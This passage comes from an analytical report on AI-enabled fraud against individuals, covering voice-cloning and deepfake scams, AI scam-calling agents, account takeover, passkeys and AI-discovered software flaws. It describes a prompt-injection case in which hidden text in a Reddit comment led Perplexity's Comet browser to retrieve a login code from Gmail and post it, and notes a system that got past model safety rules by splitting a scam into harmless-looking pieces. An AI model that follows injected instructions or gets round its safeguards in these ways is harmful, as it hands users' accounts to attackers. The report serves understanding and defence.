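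Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, the American organization for older people. That is 39%, close to their 37% share of all losses reported to the FBI, so AI-labeled fraud as a whole doesn't fall especially on older people, either.

The total is low partly because each victim takes so much work. Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) describes how Deborah Del Mastro heard what sounded like her terrified daughter, in an ordeal that lasted five hours. A scammer who stays on the phone with one victim for that long can't call anyone else.

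Small gangs can still profit from voice cloning. In September 2026, Greek police arrested two members of a group that cloned the voices of victims' relatives. *ΕΛ.ΑΣ.: Εξαρθρώθηκε σπείρα που χρησιμοποιούσε AI για να κλωνοποιεί φωνές συγγενών* (Skai.gr, 2026) reports that four more people are in the case file. *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (Enikos, 2026) puts the group's takings at more than €1 million, perhaps a fifth of what all American victims reported losing in a year. Greece has only about ten million people, so this suggests that the American figure is much too low, although the group also committed thefts, which the €1 million may include.

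Criminals have much more reason to match a voice to a target when the target controls a company's money. In 2024, criminals took about $25 million from a British engineering company after an employee joined a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Three men now face charges over a scheme that allegedly took $129 million by imitating executives' voices, according to *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition. If the allegation is right, that scheme took about 25 times what Americans reported losing to AI distress scams in 2025. An ordinary employee who approves such a transfer usually loses the employer's money.

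### Celebrities and officials

A scammer can show one faked video to millions of people with no extra work. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, advertising it costs one cent per view. The scammer also doesn't have to search for viable targets, because they identify themselves by responding to the advertisement. Paid callers then talk only to them.

ASIC (2026), the Australian financial regulator, describes how these scams usually work. An advertisement leads to a fake news article in which a celebrity praises the investment, with invented public comments below it. Anyone who leaves contact details gets scripted phone calls and is then directed to the same kind of fake trading site that romance scammers use. AI also helps produce the surrounding websites and reviews, so a skeptical person who searches for the company finds praise. Scammers change the celebrity to suit the news.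 The most impersonated Australians in the year to June 2026 included Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and several finance commentators.

Australian records allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Losses to scams of all kinds were A$3.1 billion in 2022, just before cheap voice cloning spread, and A$2.18 billion in 2025, according to Finance Magnates. Losses to investment scams, where deepfake advertisements should matter most, fell from A$945 million in 2024 (ASIC, 2025) to A$837.7 million in 2025. The advertisements seem to have become more common over the same period. The regulator, ASIC, took down 19,400 online scams in the year to June 2026, up from 6,915, though some of that increase may reflect more searching.

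In the United States, complaints of investment fraud rose 52% in 2025. Scammers can use the same software in both countries, so much of the difference must come from something else, such as how banks, platforms and police respond.

Australians report relatively small losses to scams that they connect with a particular fake celebrity. Reports to Scamwatch, the national reporting service, put these losses at A$7.4 million for the most impersonated figures, which is under 1% of what investment scams cost in 2025. FX News Group's *Australian National Anti-Scam Centre warns of deepfake videos advertising online trading platforms* says that people lost A$8 million in 2023, across 400 Scamwatch reports, to trading-platform scams that used fake articles and deepfake videos. The two figures cover different sets of scams, and victims who lose their savings months after seeing an advertisement may have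 forgotten it by then. The figures don't suggest a sharp rise, but these fakes could still be contributing steadily to the larger total.

The FBI gives no separate total for faked endorsements. According to PPC Land, the bureau describes fake "investment clubs" that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and executives, but counts them with all other AI-labeled investment fraud.

Impersonating officials depends much less on cloning. Police say that scammers recently cloned the voice of a particular sheriff (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*). One recording of a sheriff can be used across a whole county, so this scales far better than cloning a daughter's voice. But few people know what their sheriff sounds like, and scammers can also invent an official, such as a tax inspector, so a confident stranger's voice works nearly as well. Complaints of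 government impersonation rose by 87% in 2025, yet fewer than 1% of them mentioned AI. If AI is behind the increase, it is more likely through software that makes the calls than through cloned voices.

### Agents that make the calls

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) were the first to show, in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, that a program could carry out scam calls from start to finish. They connected GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest voice model, to a web browser and tried five scams five times each, with a researcher playing a gullible victim. The agent succeeded in 36% of attempts, ranging from 20% for a bank transfer to 60% for stealing a Gmail password. For the bank transfer, it asked the victim for a username, a password and the one-time code the bank had sent, then took 20 more steps on the bank's real website to move the money.

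The paper gives an average cost of less than $0.75 per successful scam, but that excludes failed calls. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, a bank transfer scam that cost $2.51 per call and worked one time in five cost about $12.50 per success. On the same assumption, the gift-card scam rises from $0.17 to $0.85. Both amounts are far less than a victim loses. The experiment showed that the program could do the clerical work of a scam, but not that it could persuade anyone, because the victim had agreed to believe it.

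For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built an AI calling system from commercial services and recruited 240 people online to play employees of an invented company who held confidential information. The system got confidential information out of 52% of them, including 77% of those who had received no warning and 33% of those who had received the strongest one. The participants had nothing of their own to lose, so these percentages probably overstate how many people would give up real bank details, but the difference between the groups suggests that warnings help.

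Each successful call cost from $0.50 for people given no warning to $1.16 for those given the strongest warning. Multiplying each cost by its success rate gives about $0.38 per attempted call in both cases. On real phone lines, where most people hang up, success would be far rarer. If one call in a thousand worked, each success would cost about $380, which is less than the $500 median loss in Gallup's survey. At one in two thousand, each success would cost about $760, more than the median loss.

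In 2024, human callers may still have been cheaper than AI. Apart from the bank transfer, the successful calls by Fang and colleagues' agent cost between $3.50 and $9 per hour of conversation, compared with $2.25 for a worker on the worldwide average wage. The gap is narrower in practice because workers are also paid while the phone rings. Scam insiders said people were cheaper for chat too. Cheaper models remove the cost obstacle, and models are now much better at the browser work that the 2024 agent had trouble with. Bhatti and colleagues cite a later system, ScamAgent, that remembers earlier turns of a conversation and gets around models' safety rules by breaking a scam into harmless-looking pieces.

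Nobody has published a count of scam calls made by AI agents, and victims could hardly provide one, since they may not notice that a caller is an AI. Lavan and colleagues' listeners could usually recognize invented voices, but they were sitting at a computer listening for them. Phone scams take a lot of talking, which is why scammers use call centers. An AI agent can do that talking, which probably limits the number of victims when people have to do it. Cloning a relative's voice makes each call more convincing but adds work. AI agents that speak in a stranger's voice are therefore a larger risk to ordinary individuals than cloned voices of relatives, although the clones get more attention.

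### Surveys that find victims everywhere

Companies that sell protection have published much more alarming numbers. In 2023 the security software company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries. One in ten said a scammer had targeted them with a cloned voice, and 77% of those said they lost money. That would mean about 7.7% of adults had already lost money to voice cloning, when the cheap services were only a few months old. By comparison, Gallup found that 6% of American adults lost money to scams of any kind in the whole of 2025.

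A 2024 survey for Starling Bank found that 28% of adults in Britain had been targeted by voice-cloning scams within a year, which would be roughly 15 million people. The figure still circulates, for example in Illingworth's *How to Protect Your Family From Deepfakes* (2026). Müller and Choong cite McAfee's study as evidence that such scams are widespread.

Surveys like these go wrong because the crime is rare and respondents can't identify it. If 0.5% of people have really received a cloned call and 5% of the others say yes by mistake, then

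0.005 + 0.995 × 0.05 ≈ 5.5%

of the sample will say yes, and nine in ten of those answers will be wrong. An error rate of 5% is modest here. Listeners in the experiments mistook about a third of real voices for AI. If half of all adults had a suspicious call from a human stranger last year and a third of them decided the voice was artificial, a survey would find that 17% of adults had been "targeted" without a single cloned voice. Online panels add careless answers, and a question about being "targeted" invites people to count any odd call. Random sampling, as Gallup used, would fix the panel but not the respondents' ears.

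### Calling back

Teaching people to listen more carefully doesn't work well. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but didn't make them better at telling real voices from fake ones. In Müller and Choong's game, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, even though players were shown the right answer after each round. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking the caller open-ended questions, because listeners judged unscripted speech more accurately than scripted speech (77% against 57%). Those figures come from a follow-up with 30 people, who heard recordings and asked no questions themselves.

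Automatic detectors do better, but they would raise too many false alarms. The one in Müller and Choong's study was right 94.5% of the time. If one call in a thousand used a cloned voice, a detector with that accuracy would flag about 55 genuine callers for every clone.

A check that doesn't depend on the voice is more promising. The usual advice is to hang up and call the relative on a number already saved in the phone. A scammer can make an incoming call display the daughter's number, but calling that number still reaches the daughter. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) describes callers who demand secrecy and immediate payment, which help prevent this check. The check can fail if the daughter is asleep or in class, and a fake kidnapper can claim she isn't answering because she is being held. In that case, calling a second relative helps.

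No published trial measures how many people would call back in the middle of a frightening call. The nearest evidence is the fall from 77% to 33% in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, which shows that a specific warning can change what people do on the phone, at least when they are calm and playing a role.

The other common suggestion is a family password. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion recommends one in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), and participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* suggested the same thing. A password is free and would work even against a perfect clone, as long as the family never posts it online. But a frightened parent has to remember to ask for it, perhaps years after the family chose it, and to refuse a sobbing child who has forgotten it. Researchers could test this by having families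 agree on a password and phoning them with a cloned voice six months later.

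## Account takeover

In an account takeover, a criminal gains control of someone's email, bank, social or shopping account and acts as its owner. This differs from a romance scam or a fake emergency call, in which victims send the money themselves. An email account is often the most useful to steal, because most other services send their password-reset links there. Criminals automated much of account takeover years before language models existed, so AI adds most to the steps that still needed a person.

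### How often it happens and what it costs

Harrell and Thompson (2023), in the Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021*, estimate from a US government survey that about 23.9 million people, or 9% of residents aged 16 or older, were victims of identity theft in 2021. Thieves misused the bank accounts of 2.8% of residents, about 7.4 million people, and the email or social media accounts of 2.1%, about 5.5 million. The email and social media figure is closer to a count of takeovers, because a thief can charge a bank account with only a stolen debit card number. The average direct loss, before any refund, was $880.

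The same survey for 2018 also found that about 9% of residents were victims (Harrell, 2021, *Victims of Identity Theft, 2018*). The bureau redesigned the survey between those years, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Both surveys predate cheap language models, so they provide a baseline but don't measure AI's effect.

Losses reported to the FBI are far larger. *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), an FBI alert from late November, counted more than 5,100 complaints since January, with losses of over $262 million, or about $51,000 per complaint. The FBI's annual report gives about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million for all of 2025, or about $77,000 per complaint. The annual report's complaint count is lower than the alert's, presumably because analysts moved some complaints to other categories.

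These averages are at least 58 times the $880 in the victim survey, for several reasons. The FBI's cases include businesses, payroll accounts and health savings accounts. People with small or refunded losses rarely complain to the FBI, and only 7% of the survey's victims reported the crime to any law enforcement agency, while 67% went to a bank or card company. The payment method also matters. According to the FBI, thieves quickly wire the money to accounts that are often linked to cryptocurrency wallets, and Regulation E, the rule behind most American refunds for fraudulent transfers, generally doesn't cover wires. An ordinary bank password is nearly worthless because the money is hard to cash out, and a thief who can send a wire has solved much of that problem.

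### Passwords tried in bulk

In credential stuffing, software takes usernames and passwords that leaked from one company and tries them on many other sites. It works because people reuse passwords. *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (Thomas, Li and colleagues) cites two earlier studies that put the share of reused passwords at 31% and 43%.

Suppose a criminal tries a million leaked logins on Google. Google's *New research* (2017) reports that 12% of leaked records contained a Gmail address with a password, and that 7% of those passwords still worked. That gives the criminal 120,000 logins to try, of which 8,400 are correct. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google blocked more than 99.99% of automated hijacking attempts over a month. If that rate applies to all 120,000 attempts, the criminal gets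 at most 12 accounts. If it applies only to the correct logins, the criminal gets fewer than one. A shop or gaming site with weaker checks would lose many more accounts, though each would usually be worth less.

Language models can solve many of the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out, such as picking the traffic lights out of a grid of photographs. But criminals could already get people to solve them, either by paying them or by showing the puzzles to unsuspecting visitors on another site. Codes sent to the owner's phone were a bigger obstacle. They stopped every bot in Google's sample, and being able to solve puzzles doesn't give a bot access to the phone.

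The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* reports that attacks on logins rose by 32% in the first half of 2025 and that more than 97% of them were password attacks. Microsoft counted attempts, which take almost no effort, so the rise doesn't show that more people lost accounts.

### Malware and fake login pages

Password-stealing malware records what people type or copies the passwords saved in their browsers. Newer kinds also copy session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a site. Attackers also use fake login pages to collect the passwords people enter.

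Thomas and colleagues compared these thefts with company data breaches. From March 2016 to March 2017, they collected stolen logins from criminal forums, phishing kits (ready-made packages for building fake pages) and keyloggers (programs that record typing). They then checked how many of the passwords still opened the victim's Google account and how often somebody hijacked it.

| Source of the password | Number found | Password still valid at Google | Likelihood of hijacking, compared with a random Google user |
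|---|---|---|---|
| Company data breach | 1.9 billion logins | 7% | 10 times |
| Keylogger | 788,000 possible victims | 12% | about 40 times |
| Fake login page | 12.4 million possible victims | 25% | 400 times |

Phishing pages ranked worst partly because they collect the victim's current password. They can also collect details that help the thief impersonate the victim. Google checks whether a login comes from a familiar place and device. Of the phishing kits, 83% recorded the victim's location and 18% asked for a phone number.

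These odds are per victim, so they don't show which kind of theft caused the most hijackings. The study found about 150 times as many leaked logins as phishing victims. If the same share of each group used Google, and the odds apply to everyone in each group, breaches caused nearly four times as many hijackings as phishing. If only the 12% of leaked logins with a Gmail address belonged to Google users, and every phishing victim had a Google account, phishing caused about twice as many hijackings as breaches. The leaked logins also include repeats, which makes the second estimate more plausible.

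Criminals put more labor into exploiting a stolen account than into stealing it. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately leaked the passwords to 100 email accounts, and most of the intruders searched the old messages for financial information. A language model can read a mailbox far faster than a person, and Carlini and colleagues showed that cheap models are good at finding passwords in email.

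How much a model helps criminals search stolen mailboxes depends on how many they have. The most popular phishing kit in Google's study had 2,599 users, who stole 1.4 million logins, or about 540 each. At a 25% success rate, each criminal could open 135 mailboxes and spend half an hour on each in under two weeks. A model would save such a small operator some tedious work but wouldn't make a new kind of crime possible. A gang with a hundred thousand mailboxes would gain much more, because it could never read them all by hand. With a model, it could pick out the owners who have cryptocurrency or whose messages reveal a pending house purchase.

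AI could also help attackers get malware onto computers. Microsoft (2026) lists "ClickFix" among the techniques that remain effective. It shows people a fake error message or verification check and persuades them to run a harmful command themselves. A model can write that message in any language, but attackers can reuse one good version on everyone, so AI saves them little work per victim.

### Pages that pass on one-time codes

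Many services use multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, often a code sent by text message. Criminals get around this with fake pages that relay the login while it is happening. The victim types a password into the fake page, and software enters it on the real site. The real site texts a code to the victim, who types that into the fake page too. The software enters the code before it expires, which gives the criminal access to the account.

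This chain was fully automatic without AI. A program only has to copy text from one form to another, and kits that do this were already circulating when Google ran its second study. In that study, Doerfler and colleagues examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for a second proof of identity, and the researchers recorded how often the intruder failed to provide it.

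| Second proof | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key (a small device plugged into the computer) | 100% | 100% | too few to measure |
| Tapping "yes" on a registered phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an app | 100% | 94% | too few |
| Code to a backup email account | 100% | 92% | too few |
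| Stating the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Stating the phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Stating the last login location | 100% | 10% | too few |

Out of 1,000 criminals who had phished a password, about 900 would have got past a question about location, 740 past one about the phone number, 40 past a text message code and 10 past a tap on a phone prompt. The largest gain by far came from replacing a question with a check that relies on something the owner physically has. Text messages did worse than the tap, probably because a code doesn't show who is logging in. The prompt shows the device and location of the login, so the owner can notice that it comes from the wrong country.

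The table somewhat overstates how well the defenses work. Intruders who gave up were counted as stopped, and some bots may only have been checking whether the password worked. The sample also includes only attackers whom Google could identify. On the other hand, only about a fifth of the 400,000 phished accounts that the researchers checked had any new login activity. Criminals either had not yet used the rest or wanted the passwords for other sites, which fits older evidence that they hold far more passwords than they can use.

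The last column of the table covers only 453 challenges to intruders on 214 accounts, so its figures are rough, but it still shows how patient attackers who focused on one person fared against the same defenses. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) describes gangs that charged about $750 to break into a single account. They posed as relatives, colleagues or officials, and if the first message failed they kept trying, sometimes for more than a month. Google estimated that one user in a million faced this level of risk.

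At $750 a person, this service costs more than the typical scam victim loses, so it isn't worth buying to rob an ordinary individual. But most of what the gangs sold was research, writing and persistence, and a language model can supply all three cheaply. If bulk phishers became as good as those gangs, the share of attacks that beat a text-message code would rise from 4% to 24%, and the share that beat a tap on the phone from 1% to 10%. That is a worst case, because some of the gangs' success probably came from choosing their moment and from tools that a phisher can't use on thousands of people at once. Still, the protections that most people rely on were tested mainly against attackers who made little effort, and language models make it easier for those attackers to do better.

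### Newer evidence on logins

Most of the recent figures count attempts or describe organizations, so they can't replace Google's two studies. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) states that multifactor authentication can block more than 99% of attacks on people's logins. But 97% of those attacks target passwords, and bots carry out most of them, so a second proof of identity that stopped every bot and no phishers could still block about 97% of attacks. The figure is good evidence that a second proof is worth having, but poor evidence of how well a text-message code protects an account from someone trying to get hold of the code.

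Stolen passwords have become a less common way into companies. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), Verizon's annual study of breaches found software flaws ahead of stolen logins for the first time in its 19 years. Security Point Break (2026) gives the shares as 31% for flaws, up from 20%, and 13% for logins, and attributes part of the decline in logins to a change in how Verizon counts them. Intruders who find a flaw in a company's server don't need an employee's password, but ordinary individuals don't run servers, so the trend is weak evidence of whether criminals are losing interest in their accounts.

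### SIM swaps and callers from "the bank"

In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades or bribes someone at a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card the criminal controls, so that text-message codes go to the criminal. The work is mostly talking to customer support while pretending to be the victim, which a voice model with the victim's personal details might do well.

The FBI received 1,075 complaints about SIM swaps in 2023, 982 in 2024 and 971 in 2025, and reported losses fell from $48.8 million to $17.4 million over the same period. Complaints should have risen if AI had made SIM swaps much easier. Some swaps may be recorded under other categories, because a victim may not know how the thief got in. Even so, the decline suggests that something other than the effort of persuading phone companies limits these attacks. Each swap takes effort and cuts off the victim's phone service,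 so it makes most sense against people with large cryptocurrency balances.

Callers who pose as the victim's own bank are a bigger problem for ordinary individuals. According to the FBI, the victim gets a call, text or email about a suspicious payment and "confirms" their identity by giving a password and a one-time code. The criminal uses these to log in and reset the password, which locks the owner out. In one variation, the first caller says somebody has used the victim's details to buy firearms, then passes the call to a second criminal who claims to be from law enforcement. Other criminals buy search advertisements that imitate a bank's and lead customers to a fake login page.

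Account takeover by phone needs a person, or something that talks like one, for every victim, so it is the route into accounts where AI can add most. The agent that Fang and colleagues tested on a cooperative "victim" cost $2.51 for each successful bank call. If only one call in a thousand worked on real people, and every failed call cost as much as a complete one, each success would cost about $2,500. That is nearly three times the $880 average loss in the identity-theft survey, but only a twentieth of the average loss in the FBI's alert. Real failures would cost far less, since most people hang up within seconds, so the calls could become profitable against people with ordinary balances, provided the thief can still get the money out.

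If a thief uses the code to make an electronic payment, American rules generally treat it as unauthorized, even though the customer gave the code away, and the bank has to refund it. But if the caller talks the customer into moving the money to a "safe" account, the customer has authorized the payment and generally isn't owed a refund. Criminals who can hold a convincing conversation therefore have a reason to ask for the transfer directly instead of stealing passwords.

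### Why a passkey defeats a fake page

A passkey replaces the password, a secret that both sides know, with a private digital key that can produce signatures and a matching public key that can only check them.

1. When someone sets up a passkey, their phone or computer creates the pair. It keeps the private key, gives the public key to the site, and records the site's web address.
2. At the next login, the site sends a long random number. The browser tells the device which address the request came from.
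3. The device looks for a passkey for exactly that address. If it finds one, it asks for a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, then signs a message that contains the random number and the address.
4. The site checks the signature with its public key. Because the number is new every time, a signature copied from an earlier login is useless.

On a fake page, the process fails at the third step because the device has no passkey matching the lookalike address. Even a victim who is completely fooled has nothing to type. A relaying page can't get around this by fetching a random number from the real bank, because any signature would include the fake address and the bank would reject it. The security keys in the 2019 study work on the same principle. They stopped every attack, but there were so few attempts that the margin of error for phishing was 28 percentage points. The mechanism itself is stronger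 evidence, because the device compares addresses, and that check doesn't depend on how convincing AI makes the page or the criminal's writing.

The FBI warns in its alert that multifactor authentication won't help someone who has landed on a fake login page. That is true of codes, which a person can read and type into any page, but not of passkeys. Microsoft's 2026 report lists passkeys and other phishing-resistant methods among the best safeguards.

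Google said in October 2024 that people had used passkeys on more than 800 million of its accounts, and Microsoft said in May 2025 that its customers were registering nearly a million a day. By then both companies were also offering passkeys to people who hadn't asked for one. The companies' figures are a poor measure of how many people are protected, because most accounts with a passkey still accept a password. A fake page can claim that the passkey isn't working and ask for the password, so the protection is complete only when the site stops accepting passwords.

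### What a passkey doesn't stop

Every site needs a way to let people back in when they lose their phones, and criminals can use it too. In the 2019 study, 8% of phishers who were asked for a code sent to the victim's backup email account supplied it, and Doerfler and colleagues suspected that some of them had broken into that account as well. A site that uses a passkey for login but resets access by text message is only as secure as the text message.

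Companies keep these weaker routes because strict ones lock out their own customers. In an experiment at Google, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when the site asked for it, and 34% couldn't remember their secondary email address. More than half of legitimate users failed the challenge they were given, although 97% got into their accounts soon afterward. Criminals exploit the same leniency when they phone support staff and pose as desperate customers. These calls take a lot of talking, so AI callers could reduce the human labor this route requires just as passkeys close the others.

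Malware on the victim's computer can copy the session cookie after a secure login. The site then treats the thief's browser as already logged in. Sites can limit the damage by ending sessions early, tying them to one device, or asking for the passkey again before a payment.

Passkeys also don't protect victims who log in themselves and send money to a criminal, as in many investment and romance scams. If passkeys make stolen logins scarce, some of the criminals who now steal them will probably turn to persuading victims instead, where AI helps them more.

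### Assistants that are already logged in

Some AI assistants can now operate a web browser for their users, reading email, filling in forms and buying things. They use accounts the user is already logged in to, so a criminal who controls the assistant can use those accounts without a password, code or passkey.

The usual way to attempt this is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a web page, document or email so that an assistant will read it and follow it as an instruction. A language model receives the user's request and the page's content as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the page. The injected text can be invisible to people, for example if it matches the background color.

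In August 2025, the browser maker Brave showed how an attacker could take over a user's Perplexity account through Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Brave's researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. The user only had to ask Comet to summarize the page. Comet then looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code, opened the user's Gmail to read the code, and posted both the address and the code in a reply where the attacker could see them.

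This attack scales because one comment takes the same effort to write whether ten assistants read it or a million. An attacker can also send the text by email, since an assistant that sorts someone's inbox reads the spam too.

When Anthropic began a trial of a browser-operating version of Claude in August 2025, it reported that such attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model, in a test where the attacker adapted to the defenses. The two tests used different attacks, so the exact improvement is unknown, but the success rate has clearly fallen.

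Even a 1% success rate is a lot for an attack that costs nothing to repeat. If one in five assistants that read a poisoned page has access to an account worth stealing, the page would compromise two such accounts for every 1,000 assistants that read it. Generic phishing does about equally well, since at the rates in the earlier experiments about three in every 1,000 recipients lose something. But a phisher pays to deliver each message, while people's assistants come to the poisoned page by themselves. The number of people harmed would depend on how many give an assistant this kind of access, and on what it can do without asking. An assistant that needs a fingerprint before paying a new recipient gives the criminal little more than a stolen password does.

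People are already letting AI agents into their bank accounts, as *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) reported in October. An unvetted agent isn't necessarily hostile, and many customers may simply want help with their budgets. But even an agent that nobody has attacked creates a problem for the banks' defenses. Google could block nearly all bots in 2018 partly because an automated login was a strong sign of a thief. That sign becomes weaker as more customers log in through software, and a bank that blocks every agent will shut out some customers.

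Brave's test harmed nobody, and crime statistics are poorly suited to identifying real victims. The FBI's list of crime types for 2025 has no entry for a hijacked assistant, so a complaint would probably fall under identity theft or personal data breach. The victim might not know what happened either. The bank's records would show a payment the victim doesn't remember, made from their own browser on their usual connection. The assistant's history could show what happened if the developer records which pages it read before it acted.

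## Software flaws found by AI and breaches of organizations

AI has become very good at finding software flaws, and a criminal who exploits one may not have to deceive anyone. So far the victims have mostly been organizations. Ordinary individuals are affected mainly through the personal data those organizations hold.

### A record number of flaws

The public catalog of software flaws, each identified by a CVE number, passed 100,000 entries for 2026 on November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German article, reports these figures from the security company VulnCheck. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI.

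Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws a month. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400 and attributed the number it had found to language models, according to the journalist Krebs (2026) in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports another 1,093 in November and more than 5,100 for the year.

Attackers have used very few of these software flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's research unit Talos counted 975 flaws fixed by Microsoft in September. When the fixes came out, attackers were already exploiting three of September's flaws, one of October's and one of November's, a total of five out of about 3,500.

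VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the ratio of flaws newly known to be exploited to flaws newly published fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. It was still about 1.4% in mid-November. Attackers were no more likely to use flaws found with AI, having exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers use, so it has a commercial reason to argue that raw counts mislead. But Talos found the same pattern. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while the US government's list of exploited flaws grew only 37% faster than before.

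Attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, but the total is growing fast, so attacks still increase. VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year and 1,363 by mid-November. If the two counts are comparable, the pace rose from about 80 a month to nearly 200, although better monitoring could explain some of that. Google's researchers, who use a narrower list, counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher in 2026.

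### What a flaw needs before it costs someone money

To steal money from someone through a published flaw in a home device, a criminal needs a working exploit, a device that hasn't received the fix, a way to get the exploit onto that device, and a way to turn the access into money. AI helps most with developing the exploit.

Much of the exploit code that AI has produced is useless. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025, 16.5% more than the year before, but CIO Dive reported that much of the AI-generated code behind the increase didn't work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, August 2026) found that fake AI-written exploits had become common for well-known flaws. Competent attackers can make better use of AI by studying fixes, which reveal where the flaws were. Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to compare old and new versions of a program and work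 out how to attack people who haven't updated.

How much time that leaves can be seen in VulnCheck's data on the 495 flaws.

| Time from publication to first known exploitation | Exploited flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to 1 year | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years | 93 | 19% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

If fixes are available when flaws become public, a device that installs every fix within a month avoids 61% of the 495 flaws. Faster updating can't protect against the 23% that attackers used on or before the day of publication. A third of the flaws were in software for running websites, which few households use.

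There is little sign yet that attackers have become quicker to exploit flaws in the first month after publication, when speed matters most to people who update. About 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, much the same as in the comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. The median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. AI may have made attackers faster, but the flood of new flaws could also explain the drop, because when more of the known flaws are recent, more of the exploited ones will be too.

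Phones and browsers protect their users well because they usually install fixes automatically. A maker can send one fix to hundreds of millions of devices at almost no extra cost, so this defense can spread as widely as any attack. Households have an advantage over companies, which often have to test each update before installing it and are struggling to keep up in months when Microsoft releases a thousand fixes. However, Lee Neely of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, advised Apple users in November to check every device, because updates don't always install automatically. Microsoft will supply free fixes for Windows 10 only until October 2027, and any computer still running it after that will gradually become easier to attack.

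Even against an outdated device, an exploit may earn less than an ordinary scam. Suppose a criminal can send people to either a fake login page or a page that attacks their browser. In the studies of real phishing described earlier, about 7% of visitors to a fake page went on to suffer a fraudulent transaction. The attacking page does better only if

u × k > 7%

where u is the share of visitors with an unpatched browser and k is the share of infected devices that the criminal can turn into money. If 5% of visitors are unpatched, the fake login page wins even when every infected device pays. If 20% are unpatched, the exploit wins only when more than about a third of infected devices pay. The comparison will shift as passkeys spread, because they reduce the 7% but don't stop malware from copying the session of someone who has already logged in.

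### Unreleased flaws and spyware

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists, so automatic updates offer no protection at first. Google's researchers tracked 90 of them in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 of the 90 were in products that individuals use, such as phones and desktop operating systems. The researchers linked only nine of the 90 to groups that were probably after money. For the first time, they attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments and other clients, than to states' own espionage groups.

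These attacks go to a few people because each use puts the exploit at risk. Someone may notice the infection and report it, and the maker then fixes the flaw for everyone. If an exploit costs K and each use has a probability p of exposing it, the buyer gets about 1/p uses, so each use has to be worth at least

K × p

If an exploit costs $1 million and one use in a thousand exposes it, each infected phone has to be worth $1,000 to the attacker, twice the median loss in Gallup's survey of scam victims. A government that wants to read a dissident's messages will pay far more. Spyware vendors' clients therefore have a reason to choose targets carefully, which protects ordinary people because they are of little interest to those clients.

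Cheaper exploits would weaken this protection. If AI reduced the price to $50,000, an attacker would need to make only $50 from each phone to break even. A criminal could also ignore the risk of exposure and attack as many people as possible before the flaw is fixed. Google has reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google says its own discovery of the flaw may have prevented the attack.

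Many attacks on phones still need several flaws at once, because one flaw often gets an attacker only as far as the next barrier. Charrier and colleagues found multiple exploits in 2025 that combined three or more flaws. They also found that browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days, a historic low, which they credit partly to stronger defenses. Attackers have also become better at hiding, so part of the decline may be because fewer attacks are detected.

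Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws before attackers do, and old code contains a limited number of them. Talos expects the surge in reported flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code. That would make zero-days scarcer in products that a large company maintains, but it won't help products that nobody maintains.

### Old routers, cameras and abandoned apps

A home router can run for ten years without its owner checking it, often long after the maker has stopped writing fixes. In the first half of 2026, attackers newly exploited flaws in several brands found in homes, including TOTOLINK, Tenda, D-Link, Netgear and Linksys. The bottom rows of the table matter for these devices because a four-year-old flaw that is harmless to an updated phone may still let attackers into a neglected router.

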